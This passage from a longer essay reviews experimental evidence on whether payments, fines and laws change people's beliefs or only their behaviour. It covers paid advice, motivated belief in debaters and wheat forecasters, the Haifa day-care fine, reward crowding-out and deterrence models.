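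However, Ambuehl measured harm only to the person taking the money. That seems right for someone deciding whether to eat a cricket, but if the engineer signs off on a dangerous bridge, most of the harm falls on the people driving over it. Her search for reassurance could be rational given her own gains and losses and still be bad for the drivers.

### When biased search leaves beliefs sound

A rational student would also allow for her choice of advisor. If the Bold Advisor recommends the gamble, she should put the chance that it will turn out well at only two-thirds, because this advisor recommends many bad gambles too. If it advises against the gamble, she can be certain that the gamble is bad. She will hear a recommendation three times out of four, so her average credence is

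0.75 × 2/3 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.5

With the Cautious Advisor, she will hear a recommendation only one time in four but can then be certain that the gamble is good. After a warning, her credence should be one-third. Her average is again

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.5

The higher payment can therefore change what she believes on a given occasion without biasing her beliefs. Switching to the Bold Advisor raises the chance that she will come to think the gamble more likely good than bad from 25% to 75%. But she will then be only mildly optimistic, and the rest of the time she will be certain that the gamble is bad. An onlooker who saw only that well-paid people sought encouragement and often felt encouraged could not conclude that the money had biased their judgment, and would have to check whether their beliefs were too optimistic on average.

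In Ambuehl's experiment, higher payments changed students' beliefs about whether a gamble was good. At the lower payments, they put the chance of a good gamble at 48.9% on average, close to the correct 50%. At the higher payments, the average was 56.6%. Ambuehl calls this 7.7-point rise inconsistent with rational inference. Some students may have taken the Bold Advisor's recommendations at face value, forgetting how freely it gave them. Wishful thinking could have produced the same result. In either case, the change in belief counts against the practical version of the separation claim.

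The shift had only a modest effect on the quality of decisions. Just under 20% of decisions at the lower payments were mistakes by the students' own standards, and a slightly higher share were at the higher payments. In extensions of the experiment with 348 more participants and smaller stakes, delayed losses or different odds, Ambuehl again found no case for capping payments. In a separate experiment, where people had a lot of information to search through, those who stood to earn more worked harder to find out whether accepting was the right choice.

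Payment may matter more to people who find the facts hard to establish. Ambuehl (2017) points out in *The Ethics and Economics of Incentivizing the Uninformed* that someone who knows exactly what life with one kidney is like is unlikely to change her mind about selling a kidney for an extra $1,000. Ambuehl, Ockenfels and Stewart (2022) tested the idea in *Who Opts In?* by offering people a gamble that was good if most of the solved sums on a list were correct. People could check the sums before deciding. A fivefold increase in payment raised acceptance by just under 15 percentage points when the list had 25 sums and by more than 45 points when it had 100. A rational person who finds checking hard will settle for less certainty before accepting a well-paid offer, and will more often be disappointed. Payment can therefore lead people to accept an offer knowing less about it, even when their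 reasoning remains sound.

### Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN

Ambuehl's students chose their own evidence, but other researchers have paid people to look at evidence they would normally avoid, without rewarding any particular conclusion. Proast had described his penalties similarly.

In 2020 the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla recruited 763 regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative American channel, who were willing to watch CNN. They offered about 40% of them, chosen at random, $15 an hour to do so for four weeks in September. Those offered money had to pass quizzes on the programs to be paid, and Broockman and Kalla told Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, that they answered an average of 12.4 of 15 questions correctly. According to Lempinen (2022), in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*, this group had watched an average of 14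 hours of Fox a week, and now watched 5.8 hours of CNN.

The CNN group's beliefs changed on subjects the two channels covered differently. Yale Alumni Magazine reports that the group was 6 points more likely than the others to believe other countries had controlled the pandemic better than the United States, and 6 points less likely to believe Joe Biden would end police funding. Its support for voting by mail was 7 points higher. The group also rated Donald Trump 3 points lower on a "feeling thermometer", which measures warmth toward a politician, but Broockman and Kalla found no effect on how people voted. Views on policing, climate change and race hardly changed either.

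It seems more likely that the CNN group learned some things Fox had not reported, and fitted these into their existing loyalties, than that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted in return for $15 an hour. People who were only being polite might also have said they liked CNN more or trusted Biden more, but the CNN group said neither.

Lempinen reports that after two months the viewers had almost completely returned to Fox and to their former opinions. Kalla was more cautious, telling Yale Alumni Magazine that the later data were inconclusive but that many of the effects appeared to have faded. The September opinions could still have been sincere, since people who change their news source again may honestly change their minds again. But someone who wants to influence beliefs this way may have to keep paying, unless the payment also changes what people choose to watch.

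### Uncensored news in Beijing and Türkiye

An experiment in Beijing had a more lasting effect. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave university students 18 months of free access to tools for bypassing China's internet censorship. Access alone made little difference. Nearly half the students never used the tools, and those who did spent almost no time on blocked foreign news sites.

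Some of the students also got four months of encouragement, first newsletters about foreign websites and then news quizzes with small cash prizes. According to SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, their time on the Chinese edition of *The New York Times* rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week, and they kept reading after the prizes stopped. By the end, about 23% of the newly exposed students were paying for access themselves. Chen and Yang think the students had been unaware of how useful uncensored news would be, more than afraid of it or uninterested in it.

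The students' opinions changed too. They became more critical of the government and, in forecasts that earned them money for accuracy, more pessimistic about China's economic growth and stock market. Across all the outcomes, free access and encouragement together moved the median student from the 47th percentile to the 55th. This moderate shift lasted until the end of the experiment, more than a year after the encouragement had stopped. Chen and Yang also report that the students became more likely to plan to study abroad but no more likely to take part in protests. Because the encouragement combined money with information about the websites, the experiment does not show what the prizes would have done alone.

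These students moved away from the official view, but the same method can work in the other direction. Bowles, Larreguy and colleagues (2025), in *Polarization and Exposure to Cross-Partisan Media in an Electoral Autocracy*, ran a seven-month experiment with 4,720 people in Türkiye. They gave some participants a news outlet to follow, usually one from the opposite political side. These participants received the outlet's headlines every week and could win rewards in a monthly quiz on its stories.

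Opponents of the government who followed pro-government outlets became 5 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for the ruling party, and rated the government's performance more highly. Government supporters who followed opposition outlets became 6 points less likely to say they would vote for the ruling party. A year after the rewards ended, people were still reading more news from the other side, but only the pro-government outlets had a lasting effect on attitudes to the parties. Bowles and colleagues think this was partly because these outlets covered a wider range of subjects. The results from Türkiye support Locke's complaint that making people listen to the other side need not bring them closer to the truth, since the outlets that persuaded people more durably were aligned with the state.

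Bowles and colleagues describe two other trials in which people followed opposing outlets on Facebook without changing their political opinions. In another trial, a month of opposing messages on Twitter made Republicans more conservative and had no effect on Democrats. Paying people to look at new evidence can clearly change what they believe, but the changes are usually small, and whether they last seems to depend on whether people keep looking at the new sources.

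### Learning one's side before reading the file

The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein, with several colleagues, ran experiments in which pairs of people negotiated over a lawsuit. One person played the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and both read the same evidence. Before negotiating, they predicted how much a judge would award and could earn money for an accurate prediction. Plaintiffs predicted larger awards than defendants did, and these differences made settlement harder.

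Paying the bargainers for accurate predictions did not remove the bias. But Mayraz (2011) points out in *Wishful Thinking* that wishful thinking need not have caused it. Although both sides received the same file, each may have concentrated on the arguments it expected to use, then based its predictions on what it remembered.

One version of the experiment, in which some people learned their side before reading the file and others afterwards, supports this explanation. Knowing one's side beforehand widened the gap between the two sides' predictions by 0.93 standard deviations, according to a table in *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021). A later replication by Hippel and Hoeppner found a smaller but still substantial effect of 0.39 standard deviations.

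Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues (2020), in *Bribing the Self*, used the same idea to study paid advice. Advisors recommended one of two investments to a client and earned a commission that depended on their choice. Those who learned about the commission before evaluating the investments were more likely to give biased advice than those who learned about it after evaluating them privately.

Varying when advisors learn of a commission helps to separate lying from a change of belief. An advisor who simply lies for money can do so just as easily if she learns of the commission late. If learning of it early changes her recommendation more, the commission has probably affected how she judges the investments. Gneezy and colleagues found that it did affect advisors' beliefs. The bias persisted when advisors had only a minimal justification for the better-paid recommendation and disappeared when they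 had none, which suggests that they needed some justification to persuade themselves.

Participants in this experiment were not paid for accuracy, so their stated beliefs are weaker evidence than the bargainers' predictions. Still, both experiments suggest that if the engineer's employer asked her to record her estimate of the risk before mentioning the bonus, the bonus would be less likely to affect how she read the tests.

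### Farmers, bakers and the price of wheat

Mayraz designed an experiment to rule out selective reading as far as possible. 145 Oxford students looked at charts of past wheat prices and predicted the price at a later date. In half the sessions the students were "farmers", who would earn more if the price turned out high, and in the other half they were "bakers", who would earn more if it turned out low. Everyone saw the same charts and could earn a bonus for accuracy.

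The farmers' predictions were £452 higher on average than the bakers' (p = 0.0002), on charts where prices ran from £4,000 to £16,000. The farmers would get the same amount for their wheat whatever they predicted, and a biased prediction could only reduce their bonus, so they were not being rewarded for believing that prices would be high. The result is a case of motivated belief, in which wanting something to be true seems to have made it look more likely.

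A cautious farmer might have narrowed the gap by deliberately predicting a low price, so that the bonus would make up for a low payment for the harvest. Mayraz asked the students afterwards whether they had ever shaded their predictions and left out 13 who said they had. Including them reduced the gap to £390, so deliberate shading does not explain it. Students who were more confident in their predictions were also more biased, which suggests they were not just picking numbers they liked because the task seemed hopeless.

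### When distortion should be small

Economists often explain motivated belief as a trade-off between the pleasure of a hopeful belief and the bad decisions it leads to. George Akerlof and William Dickens published a model of this kind in 1982, and Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole developed the idea in later papers. The models describe people as choosing their beliefs. This sounds like deciding to believe, which Williams argued against, but the models can also be read as describing a process that people do not notice in themselves, which Shah's account allows.

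Mayraz applies a version by Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker to the wheat experiment. Let s be how much a farmer gains for each pound the price rises, σ² her uncertainty about the price, and a the scale of the accuracy bonus. Let w be the weight she gives to looking forward to the money, and 1 − w the weight she gives to actually receiving it. If she shifts her expectation upward by d, she gains w × s × d in pleasant anticipation. She loses

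(1 − w) × a × d²/(2σ²)

in expected bonus. The loss grows with the square of the shift, and is larger when she knows more about the price. Her best shift is

d = (w/(1 − w)) × sσ²/a

So distortion should be small when people have little to gain if a belief is true, when the evidence leaves little room for doubt, or when mistakes have serious consequences. The last condition is the most reassuring because it implies that people will judge accurately when it matters.

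Mayraz also offers a rival model in which wishes affect beliefs without any weighing of costs. In that model the shift is proportional to sσ² and does not depend on the accuracy bonus, a, so varying the bonus can help to decide between the two models. If the gap between farmers and bakers were £500 with a maximum bonus of £1, the trade-off model would predict a gap of £100 with a maximum bonus of £5. Mayraz ran sessions with maximum bonuses of £1, £2 and £5, and found no decrease in the gap as the bonus rose. Mayraz could reject the trade-off model's prediction (p = 0.014) but not the rival's. The bias was larger for charts that left people more uncertain, as both models predict.

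A five-pound incentive may be too small to make anyone think harder, and rejecting one trade-off model does not rule out every such model. Still, the result gives employers reason to doubt that high stakes will stop experts from deceiving themselves.

The rival model implies that the engineer's wishes multiply the odds she gives to the unwelcome outcome by some number below one. If she refuses to sign, she loses 20 whether or not the bridge is safe, so she has no stake in its safety. Once she signs, she will be 100 worse off if it is unsafe. Suppose having that stake halves the odds. Her credence that the bridge is unsafe would fall from 0.3 to about 0.18, low enough that she would sign without any bonus. If the evidence had given her a credence of 0.98, halving the odds would lower it only to 0.96.

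In this example, the bonus gets her to sign, and having signed gives her a reason to hope the bridge is safe. The bonus doesn't make her optimistic by itself, because she receives it whether or not the bridge is safe. Mayraz mentions a 1968 study by Knox and Inkster that found something similar at the racetrack, where people became more confident in a horse once they had bet on it. Wishful thinking would explain this, but so would cognitive dissonance, or a wish to see themselves as good judges of horses.

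### Debaters with a side to defend

Schwardmann and colleagues studied 473 experienced debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, because laboratory participants are usually new to their task and have little at stake. The organizers announced a motion, such as one regretting freedom of movement in the European Union, and randomly assigned each team to argue for or against it. Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare and could not research the subject. Just before they spoke, they estimated the probability that certain factual statements were true, and could win a prize if their estimates were accurate.

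The two sides had given the same answers on average before they knew the motions. After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters gave statements that helped their side a probability about 7 percentage points higher than their opponents did. They were also about 6 points more confident that their side of the motion would win the debates in other rooms, where their own skill could make no difference. At this stage, their side hardly affected how they divided money between charities.

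The effects were about a fifth as large as the average in earlier laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that journals may have favored striking results and laboratory researchers may have picked unusually divisive topics. More experienced debaters showed about half as much bias on factual questions as the others, but were just as confident in their side.

At the two online competitions, the researchers also varied the prize for accuracy between €5 and €50. The larger prize did not reduce the bias in factual beliefs. The gap in confidence fell from about 9 points to 5, but a drop that size could be due to chance. Even at the higher prize, bias cost debaters only about €2 on average compared with the judges, who answered the same questions but had no side to defend. The prizes followed the binarized rule that Danz and colleagues criticized, but that rule tends to pull answers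 toward 50%, which would make the two sides look closer together than they were.

Hearing the other side for an hour did not remove the effect either. Debaters came away knowing more of their opponents' arguments, but the gap in factual beliefs narrowed only from about 7 points to 5, a change that was not statistically significant. On the second day of the online competitions, when most of these debates were over and debaters no longer had anything to gain from believing their assigned side, about 80% of the remaining gap was still there. This is good evidence that debaters had changed their minds, at least for a day, and were not just acting out their assigned role.

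The debaters saw no new documents while they prepared, so they were persuaded mostly by arguments they came up with themselves. Schwardmann and colleagues found that part of the effect came from debaters working harder on arguments for their own side and apparently not correcting for it. A student who forgets how easily the Bold Advisor recommends a gamble makes a similar mistake. The finding also shows how selective search and biased weighing can occur together, because people who search their memories for one kind of argument then weigh a one-sided collection.

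Evidence on whether paying people for accuracy reduces motivated belief is mixed. Schwardmann and colleagues cite one study by Zimmermann that found some effect, and studies by Coutts and by Mayraz that found none. The political surveys described earlier showed larger effects, but probably in part because payment discouraged misreporting.

### Rewards for being believed

Biased weighing of evidence is hard to measure because honest people with different background knowledge can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same report. Thaler (2021), in *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs*, notes that several earlier experiments struggled to separate it from ordinary learning and random error. Thaler asks people for a number that they think is equally likely to be above or below the true answer to a question, such as one about crime rates. They then receive a message that the answer is above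 or below their number, and judge whether it came from a source that is always right or one that is always wrong. By their own estimate, either source was equally likely to send either message, so the message gives them no evidence about which source sent it. People nevertheless tend to trust messages that suit their political party.

This gives people who supply information a reason to exploit the bias. In another of Thaler's experiments, participants who knew the answer to a political question chose whether to send someone else a true or a false message. When their pay depended on how truthful the receiver thought they were, they became 7.3 percentage points more likely to send the false message, especially when it suited the receiver's party. Receivers did not trust the paid senders any less than the unpaid ones.

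## What an incentive tells the person who receives it

The students in Ambuehl's experiment could learn nothing about the insects from the size of their offer, because the amount was random. Outside a laboratory, somebody usually chooses the amount for a reason, and the person who gets the offer can try to guess that reason. A large fee for joining a medical trial may be a sign that the trial is risky, and a notice about fines for shoplifting may be a sign that many people steal from the shop.

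The engineer could reason this way about her bonus. Her credence that the bridge is unsafe is 0.3, and a bonus of 15 will get her signature as long as that credence stays below 0.35. Suppose she then asks herself why her employer is offering it. She thinks that employers offer such bonuses for 60% of unsafe bridges, because they have usually heard something worrying, and for only 20% of safe ones. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, her credence should become

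(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.56

She will now refuse to sign. A bonus of more than 36 would be enough at her new credence, but an offer that large might alarm her further.

This is consistent with the direct version of the separation claim, because she treats the offer as evidence, as she would a crack in the concrete. But it is a counterexample to the practical version, and it involves no wishful thinking or selective reading. Her belief also moves in the opposite direction to what her employer would like. If her employer paid the same bonus for every bridge, she could infer nothing from it.

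### When a bonus is bad news

Bénabou and Tirole (2003), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, built a model around this kind of inference. An employer knows how unpleasant a task is, while the worker has only a hint, perhaps from friends or from her first few hours on the job. If she tries, she succeeds with probability θ. Success is worth V to her, plus a bonus b if the employer has offered one. Trying also costs her some effort, c, which she has to estimate. She tries if

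θ(V + b) ≥ her estimate of c

The bonus makes the left side larger, but it may also raise the worker's estimate of c. An employer who knows that the task is unpleasant will suspect that the worker has heard this too, and will worry that she won't do it without extra pay. An employer with a pleasant task worries less about this. The worker understands this, so she takes a bonus as a sign that the task is unpleasant.

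Suppose θ is 0.5 and V is 12. The task costs the worker 4 if it is pleasant and 10 if it is unpleasant, and at first the worker thinks these are equally likely. Employers with pleasant tasks never offer a bonus. Employers with unpleasant tasks offer a bonus of 8 half the time and no bonus the other half.

| What the worker knows | Chance that the task is unpleasant | Estimated cost | Value of trying |
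|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about pay yet | 1/2 | 7 | 6 |
| There is no bonus | 1/3 | 6 | 6 |
| There is a bonus of 8 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

If the worker drew no conclusions from the offer, a bonus of 2 would be enough, because trying would then be worth 7 to her. Since she does draw conclusions, an employer who offers a bonus has to pay 8. An employer who offers none can still get her to try, because she takes the absence of a bonus as a mildly good sign.

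The bonus works while it lasts, but once it ends, the worker is sure that the task costs 10 and won't do it again for an expected 6. Bénabou and Tirole argue that this early impression can last even though doing the task also teaches her about its cost, because the cost may vary from one occasion to the next, and the payoff from something like schoolwork may take years to appear.

Bénabou and Tirole do not think every incentive has this effect. It occurs only if the employer knows something the worker doesn't and is more willing to pay when the news is bad. Sometimes the news is good, as when a manager leaves decisions to the employees she considers most able and they gain confidence. Bénabou and Tirole also warn that if employers pay most where people are least willing to work, an observer who compares bonuses with effort may conclude that bonuses discourage people, even though every bonus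 increased effort.

One of their examples is a survey by Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee in Swiss districts where the government was thinking of storing nuclear waste. Support for a local site fell by half when the question included public compensation. Residents may have inferred that the site was more dangerous than they had thought. But Frey and Oberholzer-Gee attributed the fall to a weaker sense of civic duty, and the drop alone does not show which explanation is right.

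### The day-care fine

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) describes what happened when day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, began fining parents who collected their children late. Ten private centers took part for 20 weeks in 1998. All closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents had not arrived. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centers announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for parents more than ten minutes late. They dropped it without explanation at the start of the seventeenth week.

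| Average late pickups per center each week | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centers with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centers without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late pickups roughly doubled and did not fall when the fine ended. A higher price alone should have reduced them, so Gneezy and Rustichini concluded that the fine had changed how parents saw the situation. They offered two main explanations.

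The first depends on what parents thought could happen to them. The contract did not mention lateness, so a parent who was often late might have worried that the center would do something drastic, such as expelling her child. Suppose being late is worth 20 shekels to her, but she thinks it carries a 1% chance of an expulsion that would cost her 5,000. The expected cost is 50 shekels, so she comes on time. When the center announces a fine of 10, she concludes that a fine is the worst it will do and starts coming late. She keeps coming late after the fine ends because she still thinks the center is lenient. This also fits the gradual rise in lateness over the first few weeks, as parents tested how the centers would react.

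The second explanation is that the fine changed what lateness meant. Parents may at first have seen the teacher's staying late as a favor they ought not to abuse. Once the favor had a price, they could buy as much of it as they liked without guilt. To explain why lateness stayed high after the fine ended, Gneezy and Rustichini had to add another norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity". They said their data could not distinguish between the two explanations. Nobody asked the parents what they believed, so the evidence for a change of belief comes entirely from their behavior.

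*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005), an unpublished follow-up with ten centers, again found that lateness rose under the fine. This time it rose significantly further after the fine ended. Records for each family showed that the increase was largest among families who had already tended to be late. These parents may have had the most to gain from learning that the owner was lenient.

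Other tests have had more mixed results. In online surveys about a similar day-care center, people said they would be late less often if it introduced a fine and would go back to their old habits if the fine ended. These predictions are weaker evidence than parents' actual behavior, but they are a reason not to treat the Haifa result as a general rule.

Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, paid people in advance for a task. Anyone who then failed to do it left a partner with extra work. When those who failed had to pay their partner a fine, people did the task about as often on average, but those who generally cared about others did it less often and more self-interested people did it more often. When the fine went to the experimenter instead, people who cared about others did the task more often. They seem to have treated money for the partner as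 fair payment for the extra work, and money for the experimenter as a punishment. In Haifa the fines went to the owner, not to the teacher who stayed late, so parents who felt they had paid for the teacher's time were mistaken about who got the money.

A very small reward can have a similar effect. Gneezy and Rustichini also gave people 60 shekels to answer 50 questions from an IQ test. They offered some people a further 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer, and did not mention extra money to the rest. The people offered 0.1 shekels did worse than every other group, including those offered nothing extra. They may have felt that they owed a good effort in return for the 60 shekels until they were offered a tiny payment for each correct answer.

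### Rewards and later interest

Psychologists had been studying the aftereffects of rewards since the early 1970s, when Edward Deci had college students work on an interesting puzzle and paid some of them. In a later free period without pay, the students who had been paid spent less time on the puzzle than the others. In 1973 Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett found something similar with preschool children. Those who drew pictures for a promised reward were less keen to draw afterwards, while those who got a surprise reward were as keen as those who got none.

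The surprise reward did not put the children off drawing, so the effect seems to have depended on their knowing about the prize beforehand. Bénabou and Tirole's model can explain this, because a child who hears about a reward in advance may wonder why an adult thinks she needs one. Self-perception theory can explain it too, since only a child who expected the reward could conclude that she had drawn for its sake. But Bénabou and Tirole's explanation seems strained here, because their model requires the adult to know more about the task than the child does, and preschool children can find out for themselves whether they like drawing.

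Researchers long disputed whether rewards usually reduce later interest. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001) describe a 1994 meta-analysis in which Judy Cameron and David Pierce concluded that, overall, rewards do not reduce people's interest in a task for its own sake, and that teachers had no reason to resist using them. In 1999, Deci and his colleagues published their own meta-analysis of 128 experiments and found that rewards substantially reduced interest when people expected them and had to do something to earn them. Cameron and Pierce continued to argue that this effect was limited and easy to prevent.

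The disagreement was partly about which experiments to combine. Cameron and Pierce's overall average included dull tasks, while Deci and his colleagues thought a reward could hardly destroy an interest that people never had. Both choices are reasonable, but they suit different questions. A teacher who wants to know if prizes will spoil a love of reading needs the results for interesting tasks, but if most of the class dislikes reading, the results for dull tasks are more useful.

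By 2014, there were nine meta-analyses on the subject, according to *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance*. The best recent estimate comes from *When do extrinsic rewards undermine intrinsic motivation?* (Lehtivuori, 2023), which combined 142 randomized laboratory experiments. The figures below measure, in standard deviations, how much people chose to continue a task once rewards were no longer available.

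| Type of reward | Effect on later free choice |
|---|---|
| All rewards | −0.28 |
| Tangible rewards, such as money or prizes | −0.39 |
| Rewards for completing a task | −0.48 |
| Rewards for doing a task well | −0.24 |
| Unexpected rewards | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Rewards that did not depend on doing the task | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Praise and other positive feedback | 0.33 |

An effect of −0.39 means the average person who had received a tangible reward was less inclined to continue than about 65% of those who had not. This supports Deci and his colleagues on the main point. But Lehtivuori included only published studies, so the true effects may be smaller.

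Rewards had no clear overall effect on how interesting or enjoyable people said the task was. Rewards for simply taking part lowered the ratings a little (−0.16), and rewards for good performance raised them (0.11). This counts against the view that rewards mainly work by convincing people that a task is dull, because ratings should then have fallen about as much as willingness to continue. Perhaps people who have been working for money feel that they have finished once it stops. In that case their behavior changes and their opinion of the task mostly doesn't, as the separation claim would predict. Ratings may also be a less sensitive measure than behavior.

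These experiments usually use short tasks that people already liked. Rewards can introduce people to things they would not otherwise have tried. Bardach and Murayama argue in *The role of rewards in motivation* that an interest that begins with a reward can become an interest in the activity itself. This may have happened to the students in Beijing who kept reading uncensored news after their quiz prizes stopped. Lehtivuori found almost no correlation between performance pay and interest in the work (0.05), although a correlation cannot show what pay causes.

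### Laws and what other people think

A law can also be evidence of what other people approve of. If a town bans smoking in parks, a newcomer may conclude that most residents dislike smoking there. Tirole (2009), in *Motivation intrinsèque, incitations et normes sociales*, discusses how law can alter social norms in this way. *Fee vs Fine* provides some experimental support for this idea. Monetary penalties for taking money changed what participants thought the social norm was. Some participants took more when they faced a penalty, and others stopped taking anything. The change in perceived norms partly explained both reactions.

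In June 2015, the US Supreme Court legalized same-sex marriage throughout the country. The ruling gave most Americans no reward for changing their opinion, so any effect on their opinions probably came from what they learned from it. For *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage on Social Norms and Personal Attitudes* (2017), Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck surveyed 1,063 people five times before and after the ruling. People's estimates of other Americans' support for same-sex marriage rose after the ruling, but their own attitudes did not change.

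We would expect this if people treated the ruling as evidence about public opinion but not about whether same-sex marriage is right. The ruling was only indirect evidence of public opinion, because the justices are not elected and split five to four. In an experiment before the ruling, Tankard and Paluck led some participants to think that a favorable decision was likely. Those participants' personal attitudes moved along with their perceptions of norms, so the evidence does not show that such rulings cannot change private opinion.

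Studies covering longer periods have found that private attitudes do change. Ofosu, Chambers and colleagues (2019), in *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced implicit and explicit antigay bias*, used about a million responses collected online over twelve years. Antigay bias was already declining before states legalized same-sex marriage, and it declined roughly twice as fast afterwards. But in states that had not legalized it themselves, bias increased after the federal ruling. In Europe, Aksoy, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) report in *Do Laws Shape Attitudes?* that attitudes to sexual minorities improved when countries legally recognized same-sex relationships.

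These findings are compatible with Tankard and Paluck's. People can revise their view of what others think within weeks, while their own opinions may take years to follow, as they meet married gay couples or hear fewer objections from their friends. But states and countries do not adopt such laws at random. They may have adopted them when opinion was about to change anyway, in which case the laws caused less of the faster decline in bias than it seems. Bias may have increased in the other states because people resented a law they saw as coming from outsiders. A law that their own legislature passed is better evidence of what their neighbors think.

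### Threats as messages

A prohibition can reveal what the person imposing it is afraid of. Bénabou and Tirole consider parents who threaten severe punishment for smoking. Their child may conclude that smoking must be very tempting. The threat can still keep her from smoking where her parents might catch her, but it makes smoking more attractive to her when they can't.

A person who receives a threat can also learn about the person who makes it. Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), in *Credible Threats*, had 294 people play games in which one player could share money or grab most of it. In one version, sharing gave her $7 and the other player $13. Grabbing gave her $17 and the other player $3, unless he punished her, which left both with nothing. Punishing her would cost him $3, so if she thinks he cares only about money, she will ignore anything he says beforehand about punishing her.

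Dufwenberg and colleagues think that anger makes such threats believable. In their model, the second player is frustrated by the gap between what he expected and the best he can still get. If he expected $13 and can now get only $3, his frustration is 10. Accepting is then worth

3 − θ × 10 × 17 = 3 − 170θ

to him, where θ here measures how much he wants to hurt someone who has frustrated him. Punishing is worth 0, so he will punish if θ is above about 0.018. If he had expected the first player to grab, he would feel no frustration and would take the $3. A threat can therefore make itself credible. Once he has made it and thinks that she believes it, he expects her to share, and will be angry if she doesn't.

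In half the sessions, the second player could send the first a message. First players shared 58% of the time when messages were allowed and 41% of the time when they weren't. In the simpler of two forms of the game, first players put the chance that the other player would punish grabbing at 0.60 on average with messages and 0.41 without. Second players' own estimates of how likely they were to punish differed less, at 0.45 with messages and 0.38 without. First players who could receive messages therefore expected more punishment than second players planned to carry out.

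Threats seem to account for most of this. In the simpler game, first players shared 66% of the time after a threat and 46% of the time after any other message. When they grabbed instead, 43% of the players who had threatened them punished them, compared with 18% of those who had sent another message. Chance determined who could send messages, but the senders chose whether to threaten, and people who are quick to anger may be more likely both to threaten and to punish. The belief that changed was about the incentive, and any successful threat has to affect that belief. Nothing in the results suggests that the threats changed anyone's mind about whether grabbing was fair.

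### Paid fundraisers

Incentives can also affect third parties. A customer who learns that a salesman earns a commission may trust his praise of a product less. According to Medical Xpress' *Paying do-gooders makes them less persuasive* (2016), Alixandra Barasch, Jonathan Berman and Deborah Small found that payment can make advocates less persuasive even when the audience doesn't know about it.

Researchers recruited 36 people at an event for a breast cancer charity and asked each to record a video appeal for it. Some would earn $1 for every $10 their video raised. Later, 243 other people each watched one of the videos and decided whether to keep an extra $3 or give some of it to the charity. Viewers gave less in response to the paid appeals, although they did not know that anyone might have been paid. In a second study, students made appeals for community-service organizations, and viewers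 also rated the paid speakers as less sincere.

The speakers at the breast cancer event presumably cared about the cause before anyone offered them money. The payment may have made them care less, but a further study suggests that it only made them look less sincere than they were. When the researchers promised to match the donations instead of paying the speakers, the speakers seemed to raise as much as unpaid ones. Barasch and her colleagues think the prospect of personal gain interfered with the speakers' ability to express their concern. If so, the payment may not have changed their beliefs about the charity, and an observer who judged their convictions by how they came across would have underestimated how much they cared.

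## Whether conduct can be governed by incentives alone

Governments and employers often want only certain conduct, such as factories keeping waste out of rivers and drivers stopping at red lights. If incentives can get them that, it may not matter to them whether anyone's beliefs have changed. A tax office, for example, does not mind if people pay grudgingly, though a charity does need its speakers to sound as if they care.

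### The case for leaving opinions alone

Kant thought that good government did not depend on good citizens. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795) he wrote that even a nation of devils could set up a state, if they were intelligent. Suitable laws would set their selfish aims against one another, so they would behave in public as if they had no bad intentions.

Governing by incentives alone is attractive for a country whose citizens disagree about religion and justice. A fuel tax reduces driving both among people who worry about climate change and among people who think it is a hoax, without their having to agree first. It also leaves people free to think what they like. A government that only wants clean rivers has no reason to ask what factory owners believe, whereas one that needs its citizens to agree with it has a motive to control schools and newspapers. Locke's magistrate, who protects property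 and does not try to save souls, governs in roughly the first way.

A heavy enough penalty leaves people free to think a law is unjust but makes it ruinous to act on that opinion. This freedom of thought will be little comfort to those who object to the law itself.

### How large a penalty has to be

Economists since Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) have treated obedience as a calculation. Suppose a factory owner can gain g by tipping waste into a river. Inspectors catch dumpers with probability q and fine them F, and her own conscience makes dumping cost her c. She obeys if

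q × F ≥ g − c

If someone gains 100 by breaking a rule, has a 5% chance of being caught and has no conscience, the fine must be at least 2,000 to deter her. If her conscience offsets 80 of the gain, the expected fine has to offset only the remaining 20, so a fine of 400 is enough. If her conscience offsets the whole gain, no fine is necessary.

Becker noticed that raising a fine costs the state much less than hiring inspectors, which seems to favor rare but very large fines. But the owner may not be able to pay 2,000, and her decision depends on how likely she thinks she is to be caught. In a 2013 review of research on crime, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people much more than the severity of the punishment.

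The formula also treats conscience as fixed, but a fine may weaken it, as may have happened with the day-care parents. If the owner comes to see the fine as a fee for dumping, and c falls from 80 to 10, a fine of 400 no longer stops her, and the fine would have to be 1,800 to do so.

Other people's consciences also make enforcement easier. Suppose inspectors can catch 50 dumpers a year. If 1,000 owners dump, each has a 5% chance of being caught. If 900 of them refrain out of conscience, the other 100 each have a 50% chance, which is high enough for a fine of 200 to deter even an owner with no conscience. A system that seems to rely on penalties may therefore depend on most people being willing to comply without them.

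### What inspectors cannot see

When nobody is watching, q is zero and no fine is large enough to deter anyone. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that recognized official emissions tests. The regulators' incentive was effective only in the laboratory, where the cars met the limits; on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

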